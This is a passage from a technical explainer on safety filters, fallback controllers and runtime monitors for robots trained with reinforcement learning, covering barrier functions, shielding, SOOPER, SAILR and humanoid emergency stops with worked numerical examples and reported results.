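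The hard part is finding a suitable h. The robot's distance from the wall is the obvious choice, but it can leave the robot with no action that satisfies the rule. With α at 2 per second, the robot's speed in metres per second may not exceed twice its distance from the wall in metres. It may therefore travel at 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. To stay within the limit from there, it must slow down at 4 metres per second squared, but its brakes can deliver only 2.

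A *backup control barrier function* avoids this by building the fallback into the margin. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, explain the method in a tutorial. A program simulates the fallback from the current state x and takes the smallest margin along its path:

h(x) = min { h_C(φₜ(x)) for all t from 0 to T, h_S(φ_T(x)) }.

Here φₜ(x) is the state after the fallback has run for t seconds, h_C is the margin inside the safe set, and h_S is the margin inside the resting region. This h is zero or more exactly when x is recoverable. The filter then chooses the command u that

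minimises ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ḣ + αh ≥ 0.

In practice, the program imposes the condition at a limited number of points along the fallback's path.

For the wall, h is the distance that would remain after braking, d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the braking rate. The condition then becomes

acceleration ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α at 4 per second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second may hold its speed when it is 1.5 metres from the wall. At the same speed, it must brake at 0.8 metres per second squared or more at 1.3 metres, at 1.6 or more at 1.1 metres, and at 2, the brakes' maximum, at 1 metre. Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the recoverable set, so a permitted action always exists. The robot begins to brake earlier and more gently than it would under shielding. A smaller α makes it brake earlier still. With α at 1 per second, it would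 already have to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more at 1.5 metres.

The filter uses the fallback only to calculate this limit, never to drive the robot. The choice of fallback still determines the size of the recoverable set. Chen and colleagues compared these sets with the largest ones in which some controller could keep the system safe, and found that a good fallback gives a set nearly as large for many practical problems.

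Two recent papers relax the assumption that the robot has perfect information. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses errors in the robot's estimate of its own state. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses unknown quantities in the model, using estimates that the robot updates as it moves.

### Interventions the robot did not need

All three methods judge an action partly by what would happen if the fallback took over. A filter may therefore override a safe action by the task policy only because the fallback would soon be unable to keep the robot safe. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup".

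In one simulation, a robot travels to a goal down a narrow corridor that has a recess in the side wall where it can hide. A vehicle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passes through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback controller drives the robot to the recess, or keeps it at the goal if it has already arrived.

Suppose the recess and the goal are 9 metres apart, the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, and the vehicle will enter the corridor in 7 seconds. The robot can reach the goal in 6 seconds, but Model Predictive Shielding lets it continue only while it can still get back to the recess before the vehicle enters. After 3.5 seconds it is 5.25 metres out and needs the remaining 3.5 seconds to return, so the monitor turns it round, although the goal is only 2.5 seconds ahead. Gatekeeper also tests later switching times. If the robot switches to the fallback after 6 seconds, it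 is already at the goal, where the fallback keeps it still, so gatekeeper lets it proceed.

The other simulation has a car driving on a motorway. The car's own lane is clear, another vehicle is in the next lane, and the fallback is to move to an empty lane beyond it. The other vehicle is about to block the fallback's route, so shielding and the barrier filter make the car change lanes while it still can. The table shows the share of steps on which each method left the task policy's command unchanged, averaged over five trials.

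| Method | Corridor | Reached the goal? | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

Gatekeeper's search averaged 10.9 milliseconds in the corridor when it tried the switching times one after another. Trying them in parallel cut this to 1.3 milliseconds, about the same as shielding.

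These results come from two simulated scenes, which Kim and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem. Panagou, one of the developers of gatekeeper, is also a co-author of the comparison. The difference can be large, but we can't tell from these scenes how often it would matter in an ordinary building. With a better fallback, one that headed for whichever refuge it could reach in time, shielding would also let the robot in the corridor continue to the goal.

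Gatekeeper's extra freedom also adds risk. Four seconds into the invented example, the robot is 6 metres from the recess and the vehicle is 3 seconds away. The robot can no longer get back in time, so its safety depends on reaching the goal as predicted. If someone steps into its path, or a detector raises an alarm about the task policy, an immediate switch to the fallback leaves the robot in the corridor when the vehicle arrives. Shielding would never have allowed this state. If the predictions are right, both methods keep the robot safe, and shielding's turn back to the recess is unnecessary. But gatekeeper needs the predictions to be right for longer, and in Kim and colleagues' corridor it used predictions up to 10 seconds ahead. An engineer could reasonably prefer shielding around people, because their movements are hard to predict for even a few seconds.

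With any of these methods, a cautious fallback or a pessimistic model leads to more unnecessary interventions. Errors in filters that learn the recoverable set from data have the same effect.

### A Simplex monitor on a wheeled robot

Simulating the fallback at every check takes time and may not always finish. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, did most of the work before deployment. Their robot follows a path along a pavement and must stay within 1 metre of it. For each trusted controller, they calculated the position and heading errors from which it could bring the robot back without crossing that limit. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. They made a separate table for each range of path curvature. While driving, the monitor uses only the tables for the bends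 just ahead, which permits larger errors than a single table for all bends would.

The robot has two trusted controllers, both versions of a standard path-following rule. The one designed for 1 metre per second can recover from a wider range of errors than the one designed for 1.5 metres per second. The monitor lets the untrusted controller continue if either trusted controller could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the monitor can switch between the trusted controllers if that would be quicker.

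Jäger and colleagues also guard against rapid switching. Under Bastani's rule, the task policy gets control back as soon as its next action passes the check, so a robot near the boundary of the recoverable region may alternate between controllers many times a second. In Jäger's newer design, the trusted controller keeps control until the robot is well inside that region.

In simulations that used the same equations as the tables, predicting one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds, was enough. Jäger and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations in which a fault reversed the untrusted controller's steering, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. They then injected faults on the real robot as it drove in circles. The table combines their results for three curvatures and three choices of trusted controller.

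| Prediction | Largest deviation | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The one-step monitor that had never failed in simulation let the real robot stray more than 11 metres off its path. As with the dusty floor in the braking example, real conditions differed from the model. The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the tables were based on sharper turns than the robot could make. Predicting further ahead makes the monitor intervene earlier, which compensates for the missing physics. But Jäger and colleagues found the right number of steps by trial, so the proof does not cover that choice. They suggest adding the missing effects to the calculation made before deployment.

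With no violations in 70 interventions, the true rate could still be as high as about 4% per intervention. That sample is too small to show that the limit is broken less often with 15 steps than with 10, though 15 steps clearly reduced the largest deviation. All three violations at 10 steps occurred when the robot had both trusted controllers available and switched directly to the faster one during a recovery. A second fallback can make things worse if the model is wrong about when to use it.

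The monitor was fast enough for the 50-millisecond control cycle. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average one, and measurements alone cannot rule out an even slower one. Jäger and colleagues say that the gap needs a proper timing analysis.

Finally, Jäger and colleagues let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track. The network had learned by imitating a human operator rather than by reinforcement learning. Over three runs with a 12-step prediction, the monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second each time, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. This excludes interventions at the start and end of the track, which they attribute to breaks in the path. They report no runs without the monitor, so the network might have stayed within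 the limit on its own.

### Barrier functions on an arm and a humanoid

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, tested barrier functions on real robots running policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their filter finds the joint accelerations that come closest to what the policy intended while respecting limits on joint position, speed and torque and keeping the robot's parts from hitting each other. For a joint at angle q with an upper limit q₊, the position rule is

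q̈ ≤ −λq̇ + (λ²/4ζ²)(q₊ − q),

where q̇ is the joint's speed, q̈ is its acceleration, and λ and ζ are constants that set how early it must slow down. With λ at 10 per second and ζ at 1, a joint that is 0.1 radians from its limit and moving towards it at 0.5 radians per second must slow down at 2.5 radians per second squared or more.

The first robot was a Kinova arm running a policy trained without safety limits. When the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits. In ordinary conditions, the filter did not measurably change the arm's path, to within half a millimetre.

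The second robot was a Unitree H1 humanoid, whose walking policy had already been trained with a method that discourages breaking limits. The table shows how many times per second the real robot broke each kind of limit. One version of the filter stays close to the policy's torques, and the other stays close to the accelerations those torques should produce.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, matching torques | Filter, matching accelerations |
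|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version of the filter cut total violations by 92%, but nearly all of the reduction was in torque violations, which a program can also prevent by capping the torque command. Speed violations fell by only a quarter with one version and rose with the other. In simulation, where the model was accurate, the filter removed every violation.

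The manufacturer's model of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected most of this error by hand and had the robot estimate the remaining unexplained forces as it walked. They also prove that if unexplained forces can change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, the joint can exceed its speed limit by at most δ/λ. With λ at 10 per second and δ at 2 radians per second squared, that is 0.2 radians per second. This bound applies only while the filter can find an action that satisfies all its rules.

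These barrier functions do not simulate a fallback, so they cannot guarantee that a permitted action exists. On uneven ground in simulation, the rules conflicted at a rate of about 5% with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. When they did, the robot either resisted all joint motion or returned to the policy's command with the torque capped. The choice between these two responses made no significant difference to how long the robot kept going.

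Muraccioli and colleagues also commanded the simulated humanoid to walk fast, with 200 trials per controller. Without the filter, the median trial lasted 2.59 seconds, and every trial ended because the robot exceeded a joint limit or hit itself. With the filter, the median rose to 2.96 or 3.10 seconds, and every trial ended in a fall. The filter had no rule about balance, so it could keep every joint within its limits while the robot toppled. To prevent falls, a filter would need to predict whether the robot could still come to a stable stand. That is much harder to calculate than a stopping distance, and engineers may have to leave it to a learned monitor.

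## Learning to outperform the fallback without losing its protection

A filter that protects a robot can also stop it from learning. Suppose the office robot's fallback takes over whenever an obstacle is less than a metre away. The task policy then never steers through a doorway, so it never learns how, even if it could do so safely. Rana and colleagues saw a similar effect when a low floor gave their prior nearly all the control.

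Training without a filter and adding one later causes a different problem, because the policy may depend on actions that the filter blocks. For example, a policy might have learned to cut a corner at full speed. When it proposes the turn, the filter brakes, and because the robot has hardly moved, the policy proposes the same turn and the filter brakes again. Engineers call this *chattering*. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) demonstrated the problem on a small Crazyflie drone. A policy trained without the filter followed its planned path poorly with the filter added, while a policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and tracked the path better.

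### Treating an intervention as the end of a run

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that uses a fallback to protect the robot during training and teaches the policy to avoid needing it. Before each action, SAILR estimates how much the action would raise the risk of failure compared with switching to the fallback immediately. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the fallback takes over. With a threshold of 0.1 percentage points, an action that raises the risk from 2.0% to 2.3% triggers the fallback. If the risk is 99% either way, SAILR does not intervene, because the fallback would not lower it.

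The learning algorithm treats an intervention as the end of the run and gives it a reward of −1. An ordinary reinforcement learning method can then search for a policy that earns reward without triggering the fallback. If the risk estimates are accurate and training gets close to the optimum, the finished policy on its own is nearly as safe as the fallback.

Even a small threshold can weaken this guarantee substantially, because small increases in risk add up over a run. With a discount factor of 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 percentage points can raise the guaranteed limit on the chance of failure by 10 percentage points.

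SAILR can also reduce performance, because the best policy may need actions that trigger the fallback. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and the discounted total is at most 100. If the best policy has a 5% chance of triggering the fallback, the guarantee allows the learned policy to score up to 10 points lower.

### A cautious policy and a safety budget

Wendl, As and colleagues object in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that SAILR comes with no conditions under which interventions become rarer as the robot learns. Their method, SOOPER, starts from a *policy prior*, a cautious policy that performs the task safely but not very well. The policy prior serves as both the fallback controller and the starting point for the task policy.

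The designer sets a cost budget d, which here caps the expected total for an episode. As the robot works, SOOPER collects its experience and trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state. A further network uses those predictions to estimate what it would cost to take the proposed action and follow the prior from then on. The task policy keeps control as long as

C + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d.

Here C is the cost so far in the episode, γ is the discount factor, t is the number of steps taken, and Q(s, a) is the estimated future cost of taking action a in state s. Q is the expected discounted total of

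cost + λ × disagreement between the networks.

The second term makes SOOPER's estimate pessimistic. Where the networks disagree, it raises the estimated cost of following the prior above their average prediction.

Suppose the budget is 5 and all figures are already discounted. At one check, the robot has incurred a cost of 3.0 and the estimate is 1.6. The total of 4.6 is within the budget, so the task policy continues. Its action adds 0.8, bringing the cost so far to 3.8. The estimate for its next action is 1.4, and the total of 5.2 exceeds the budget, so the prior takes over. In the version that Wendl and colleagues prove safe, the prior then keeps control until the episode ends.

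The robot should still meet its budget, because the earlier estimate of 1.6 included both the action that cost 0.8 and the prior's later actions. On average, about 0.8 of that estimate remains for the prior, so the expected total is still about 4.6.

While the monitors in Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper check whether the fallback can avoid every violation, SOOPER checks whether the fallback can keep the total cost within the budget. SOOPER may therefore allow some contact with obstacles if the designer has assigned contact a low cost.

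More experience lets the task policy keep control for longer. Suppose 0.5 of the 1.4 in the example came from disagreement. If further training cut that part to 0.2, the total would fall from 5.2 to 4.9 and the policy could keep control.

### How the policy learns to need the prior less

The task policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes cannot damage anything. When a simulated action would trigger the switch, the episode ends and the policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the prior would have received from that point.

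Suppose a simulated car has earned 20 points when it heads for a narrow gap and triggers the switch to the prior. The prior would take a longer route and earn another 15, for a total of 35. If another route earns 45 without triggering the switch, training will favour that route. If the best alternative earns only 30, the policy will keep handing over to the prior. SAILR's fixed penalty discourages every handover, whereas SOOPER discourages a handover only when the policy can do better without one.

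Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings from the simulated episodes. On a cart-pole task and a simulated race car, the policy got no signal that it was triggering the prior, and it failed to reach the best performance possible within the budget. With the early endings in place, the prior took over less often as training went on.

A policy trained only to maximize reward might never collect the data needed to learn that a faster route is safe. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus to the simulated reward wherever the networks disagree, which leads the policy to explore unfamiliar states. The same disagreement raises the estimated cost, so the switch stops the policy from entering states where the prior might exceed the budget. In the cart-pole task, a small bonus led to too little exploration, and a large one made the policy waste time in states that earned little reward.

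### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem states that, with high probability, every training episode's expected cost stays within the budget d. This probability is the chance that the model's error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere and throughout training. If that chance is 95%, there is a 95% chance that no episode's expected cost exceeds d.

The other theorem limits *regret*, the reward that the robot loses by not following the best policy within the budget. Adding up the loss over N episodes gives a total that grows no faster than

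Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ were constant, a hundred times as many episodes would bring only ten times as much total regret, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. But Γ grows with N as well. For the average loss to shrink towards zero, Γ must grow more slowly than N^(1/7), which holds for very smooth dynamics but not for every system that a network can model.

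SAILR's guarantee covers only the final policy, so the robot could perform badly throughout training. A limit on total regret also covers the training episodes, which matters for a robot that learns while it works.

### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume smooth dynamics, with known limits on how sharply a small change in the state or action can alter the result. Driving on an open floor roughly fits this assumption, but a collision does not, because a millimetre's difference can determine whether a wheel clips a tyre. The theorems also assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve. Wendl and colleagues broke this assumption in a test by adding uniform noise of up to 0.25 to commands on a scale from −1 to 1, and SOOPER stayed within its budget.

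The error bars are harder to test. If the models in the ensemble agree on a wrong prediction, as they might with the glass door, the estimated cost will be too low and the robot will switch to the fallback too late. Wendl and colleagues found their ensembles reliable in practice, but the proof covers a different kind of model with known mathematical properties.

The theorems' most demanding assumption is that, from every state, the prior's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget. This is similar to having to verify the prior in every state, including states it would never reach by itself, although the task policy needs no such verification.

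The safety proof only requires the prior to meet the budget from the starting states. After that, the switch relies on the estimated cost. Requiring the prior to meet the budget from every state matters more for regret. Suppose the best safe policy takes a bend at 3 metres per second, but the prior cannot hold the car on the track at that speed. Even a perfect model would predict a high cost for handing over in the bend, so the switch would trigger before the car got there. The task policy could then never take the bend at 3 metres per second.

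The guarantee also covers only the expected total cost, so, as with other average-cost budgets, a policy can meet it and still have a rare, serious crash. Discounting makes late crashes count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash with a cost of 10 at step 200 adds only 1.3 to the total. Wendl and colleagues list limiting the probability of reaching particular states as future work.

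### Simulated tasks and a real race car

For the main simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained each prior under one set of dynamics and continued learning under another, changing properties such as motor strength and pole length. For a race car, they left the interaction between tyres and ground out of the prior's training and added it afterwards. They ran five tasks with five random seeds each and estimated costs from batches of 128 trajectories.

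SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it matched or beat every other method that met the budget, including SAILR. In another test, the policy had to swing up a pole using three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels instead of exact measurements. It came close to the best possible performance and again stayed within the budget.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres despite delays in its controls and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. Over five seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior's reward, and the measured cost met the constraint throughout training. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on the prior while meeting the constraint.

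The cost in this task depended on the car's kinetic energy while it was too close to a tyre, so a collision at twice the speed had four times the cost. The budget therefore reflected both how often collisions happened and how much harm they might do. But the published results are averages across seeds, so they can stay within the limit even if an individual run includes a hard collision.

Most of these priors were trained in simulators, others came from recorded data, and none was a simple hand-written controller. For the main simulated tasks, training used domain randomisation and penalised the prior for entering states where the variations led to different outcomes. This is a sensible way to make the prior cautious, but it means the fallback is also a learned policy.

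Wendl and colleagues tried a hand-made fallback that simply braked. The task was to reach a target half the size of the one the prior had trained on. Braking kept the robot within its budget, but the policy learned more slowly than with SOOPER. The braking version also used SAILR's rule for when to use the fallback instead of SOOPER's, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference. When the task policy started from scratch, it failed to learn within 200 episodes with either fallback. Much of SOOPER's speed therefore came from starting with a policy that could already do most of the task.

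### Shielding with a model that is still being learned

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) limit the probability of a violation instead of the expected cost. Their method uses the same logic as Model Predictive Shielding, but the robot learns the dynamics from experience.

Their model is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the result of an action from similar recorded actions and gives a wider error bar when the action is less like the recorded ones. The fallback is a linear feedback rule that pushes the robot back towards a balanced state. They assume that engineers have already found a region around that state that the robot never leaves under this rule.

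The monitor predicts a range of likely states, which widens with each predicted step. It permits the proposed action only if the whole range stays within the safety limits and ends inside the region around balance.

Suppose a pole may lean by at most 12 degrees, and the monitor allows a 0.01% chance of exceeding this limit. If the predicted lean follows a bell curve, this requires a margin of 3.72 standard deviations. With a predicted lean of 5 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5, the upper bound is 10.6 degrees and the monitor permits the action. With a standard deviation of 2, the upper bound is 12.4 degrees and the fallback takes over. Checking such a small probability by random simulation would take about 46,000 runs without a failure for 99% confidence, which is too slow to repeat at every step.

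The tolerances add up over an episode. At 0.01% per step, a 200-step episode has at most a 2% chance of a violation if the model's assumptions hold. Goodall and Belardinelli list the corresponding 98% lower bound on the chance of avoiding a violation in their cart-pole task, but the tolerance they give is 0.001%, which would raise the bound to 99.8%.

The experiments covered ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table shows average reward at the end of training, with the measured probability of safety in brackets. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are standard methods that limit only the average cost.

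| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Model Predictive Shielding | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 (100%) | 43.2 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Reach a target past an awkward obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | −1.8 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
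| Hop forward on one leg | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The new shield recorded no violations at the end of training on any of the ten tasks. On seven, it matched or beat the reward of every other method that had a perfect safety score. This is a good result because Model Predictive Shielding had the advantage of exact dynamics and a version of the tasks without noise. The comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is less fair, since neither had a fallback controller.

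Shielding reduced the robot's reward in the moving-pole task to less than a fifth of what PPO-Lagrangian achieved. The robot also broke its limits early in training, before the Gaussian process had become accurate. A designer who cannot accept any violations would need to collect enough data to calibrate the model before letting the policy explore.

The hopping robot's perfect safety score hid a complete failure to learn. Its shield intervened at every step, so the full 1,000 points it collected for staying upright over 1,000 steps came entirely from the fallback. It earned nothing for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli blame the fallback and the small region in which they could prove it safe. A linear rule that holds a robot near one balanced pose is poorly suited to hopping, which requires leaving that pose repeatedly.

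### Training through the filter used at deployment

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce long-run performance if the robot uses it during both training and operation. The paper treats the filter as part of the robot's environment. If the filter brakes when the policy proposes full speed, the policy learns that proposing full speed in that situation leads to braking.

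The proof assumes a perfect filter, which permits every action after which some controller could still keep the robot safe indefinitely and replaces every other action with a safe one. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter never changes them and the policy earns the same reward as it would without the filter. No other policy can earn more through the filter, because the robot still carries out only safe actions. The highest reward possible with the filter therefore equals that of the best safe policy.

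A practical filter also blocks some safe actions, so the argument no longer holds. If its fallback brakes at half strength, the filter keeps the robot further from obstacles than necessary, and training cannot recover the lost performance. In the extreme case of the hopping robot, every action the policy proposes has the same result, so the policy has nothing to learn from. The proof also requires a fixed filter, but the switches in SOOPER and the Gaussian-process shield change as their models improve.

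In simulation, Oh and colleagues trained a small car to reach a goal among pillars and to circle quickly inside a walled square. One filter, which simulated a learned fallback until the car reached a safe stop, allowed no violations on either task in five training runs. A faster filter, which relied on a network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or ordinary training that ended each episode at a violation. Policies trained with either filter finished with at least as much reward as those from the unfiltered methods.

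*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extended this approach to games between robots. Two simulated Unitree Go2 robot dogs played on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. In one version, an attacker had to reach a line before time ran out while a defender tried to stop it. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers' method, S2C, first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policies through that filter and keeps the filter at deployment.

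They also trained policies with four other methods and tested each with and without the filter. The table gives results for the attack and defence game. A game is safe if the robot commits no violation.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Safe games, no filter | Wins, filter added | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 68.1% | 69.7% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
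| Subtract a penalty for violations | 51.4% | 68.9% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63.0% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 71.4% |

S2C, which used the filter in both training and deployment, won 77.5% of its games and played 87.9% safely. Adding the same filter only after training usually made a policy safer, but three of the four methods then won fewer games. The method that ended episodes at violations became no safer, and its win rate fell by 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept producing actions that the filter had to correct.

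The effect depended on the game. When both robots had the same task, adding the filter changed the other methods' win rates by at most 7.4 points, and one of them avoided violations in 91.5% of matches, compared with 90.0% for S2C. S2C still won 76.5% of its matches, while no other method won more than 56%. Even with S2C's learned filter, roughly one match in ten included a violation in both games.

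Against a human opponent on a real field, the S2C robot scored in 7 of 10 attacks and defended successfully in 7 of 10 defences. It played safely in 8 of the attacks and 9 of the defences. The closest competing method, which ended training episodes at violations, scored in 5 attacks and defended successfully in 6 defences, playing safely in 6 and 8 respectively. Ten trials per role are too few to show that S2C was better. In these real-world trials, the robots using other methods had no filter, so only the simulations isolate the benefit of training with it.

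Changing the filter after training can create the same mismatch as adding one. If a building manager lowers the speed limit near a nursery, the policy may keep proposing speeds that the filter now rejects. The new limit should make the robot safer if the filter can enforce it, but the policy may need more training to work well under it.

### Removing the filter after training

Training through a filter does not, by itself, discourage unsafe proposals. If the policy proposes full speed towards a wall and the filter brakes in time, the policy gets the same reward as if it had braked itself. Without the filter, the robot would hit the wall. Goodall and Belardinelli found that their trained policies were still unsafe without the shield, even though training had included simulated runs without it that ended at the first violation.

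Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce this dependence by subtracting a penalty from the reward,

α × (proposed command − corrected command)².

With α at 1, if the filter commands a stop (0), the policy receives a penalty of 1 point for proposing full speed (1) and 0.04 for proposing 0.2. It receives this penalty before any violation occurs, and larger corrections increase it. In the experiments, this worked better than the other penalties tested. The trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

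SAILR is the only one of these methods with a safety guarantee for the policy when it runs without the fallback. The guarantee requires that every state have at least one action that does not trigger the fallback. Otherwise, the policy may learn to enter a state where it cannot avoid the penalty if it earns enough reward on the way.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple rule predicted the height after the next action and called the fallback if it was too close to the limits. The runner never violated the limits in training but was consistently unsafe once they removed the rule. They suspect the rule left some states with no permitted action. When they replaced it with a planner that looked several steps ahead, the policy remained safe on its own.

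SOOPER's safety theorem covers the task policy together with the switch, so it does not justify removing the switch. The fact that the prior intervenes less often over time does not justify it either. Even if the prior takes over on only one trip in a thousand, the task policy might have crashed on that trip without it.

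## Stopping a robot that cannot simply be switched off

A wheeled robot that has braked to a halt stays where it is, even if its battery dies. A walking robot has to keep balancing after it stops, so its fallback controller must keep running for as long as the robot stands.

### What happens when the power goes off

On an industrial arm bolted to the floor, the red emergency button disconnects the motors from their power supply. The arm then coasts or brakes to a stop and stays there without further control. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens design of this kind, in which the button, controller and power switches together have an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours.

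If a walking robot loses power, it collapses, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the *fail-passive gap*. A fault in a standing humanoid's sensors, computer, motors or battery can make it fall.

Stopping too abruptly can also make the robot fall. In a simple model of walking, a robot comes to rest if it places its foot a distance v√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed, h the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.7 metres, this distance is 13 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second and 27 centimetres at 1 metre per second. If the command to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first.

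Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds on a Unitree G1, a humanoid a little over 1.2 metres tall. The robot worked beside a conveyor in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side that triggered a stop when someone broke a beam. After adding sensor, controller and normal wireless delays, they put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. The wireless delay can reach 192 milliseconds before the robot treats the link as lost, which raises the total to about 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed used in the relevant standard, covers about 2 metres in that time. The light curtain therefore has to stand well back from the robot, and further still if the robot might be walking towards it.

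Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's communications in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These twelve successes are encouraging but compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

### Choosing a minimum risk condition

A *minimum risk condition* is the stable state that a robot should reach after an emergency stop. The idea is familiar from self-driving cars, which may have to pull over because stopping in a traffic lane would create a new danger. For a humanoid, this state is usually standing on both feet with its arms at its sides. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) explains that operators can then attach a harness and turn off the power.

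Getting into that posture can itself be dangerous. The robot may be holding something or standing on a slippery floor, and an arm returning to the robot's side could hit a bystander.

A robot can sometimes sit down instead of standing. Agility Robotics' Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, can move away from people, stop or lower itself into a seated position, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. A seated robot has less far to fall, and if it can hold the posture without power, an operator can switch it off as safely as a robot arm. But sitting down takes time and floor space, and a seated robot cannot get out of anyone's way.

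### PRISM: predicting whether a stop will work

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method from Carnegie Mellon and Siemens for predicting whether an emergency stop would succeed at a given moment. In the paper, a G1 humanoid picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and puts it down. The fallback controller is a fixed learned policy that moves the robot into the standing posture from any starting pose. The controller has no information about the robot's surroundings, so it may swing an arm into the conveyor on the way.

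For each state x, they define

V(x) = the probability that φ_T(x) ∈ S₀ for some T ≤ T_max, and φₜ(x) ∈ C for all t from 0 to T.

As before, φₜ(x) is the state after the fallback has run for t seconds. S₀ is the standing posture, and C is the set of states in which the robot is balanced, touches nothing it shouldn't and keeps its joints within their limits. A state is *stoppable* if V(x) is at least α. If α is 0.95, the fallback must succeed on at least 95% of attempts from that state. A higher α makes the monitor more cautious.

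The stoppable states are a probabilistic version of the recoverable set, but the formula only requires the robot to reach the standing posture. A stop counts as successful even if the robot falls a second later.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from simulated stops. They record the robot as it performs its task, copy a recorded state into a simulator, run the fallback and label the state 1 if the stop succeeds and 0 if it fails. They then train a neural network to predict the label. If 90 of 100 similar states are labelled 1, the prediction that fits them best is 0.9, so the network can learn a probability from one attempt at each of many states.

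Successful stops outnumber failures, so Sun and colleagues weight the two labels differently during training, which shifts the network's output away from V. If each failure counted three times, for example, 90 successes and 10 failures would count as 90 and 30, and the network would learn 0.75 instead of 0.9. The designer therefore has to choose α by experiment.

### More simulated stops near the boundary

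Each label requires a complete simulated stop, and most states are easy to classify, so PRISM concentrates its labels on the difficult ones. It first labels states at regular intervals along three runs of the task and trains the network on them. It then finds the kinds of state on which the network's errors are largest and adds three new runs, sampling closely where such states occur and sparsely elsewhere. The difficult states tend to lie near the boundary, where a small change in pose can decide whether the stop succeeds.

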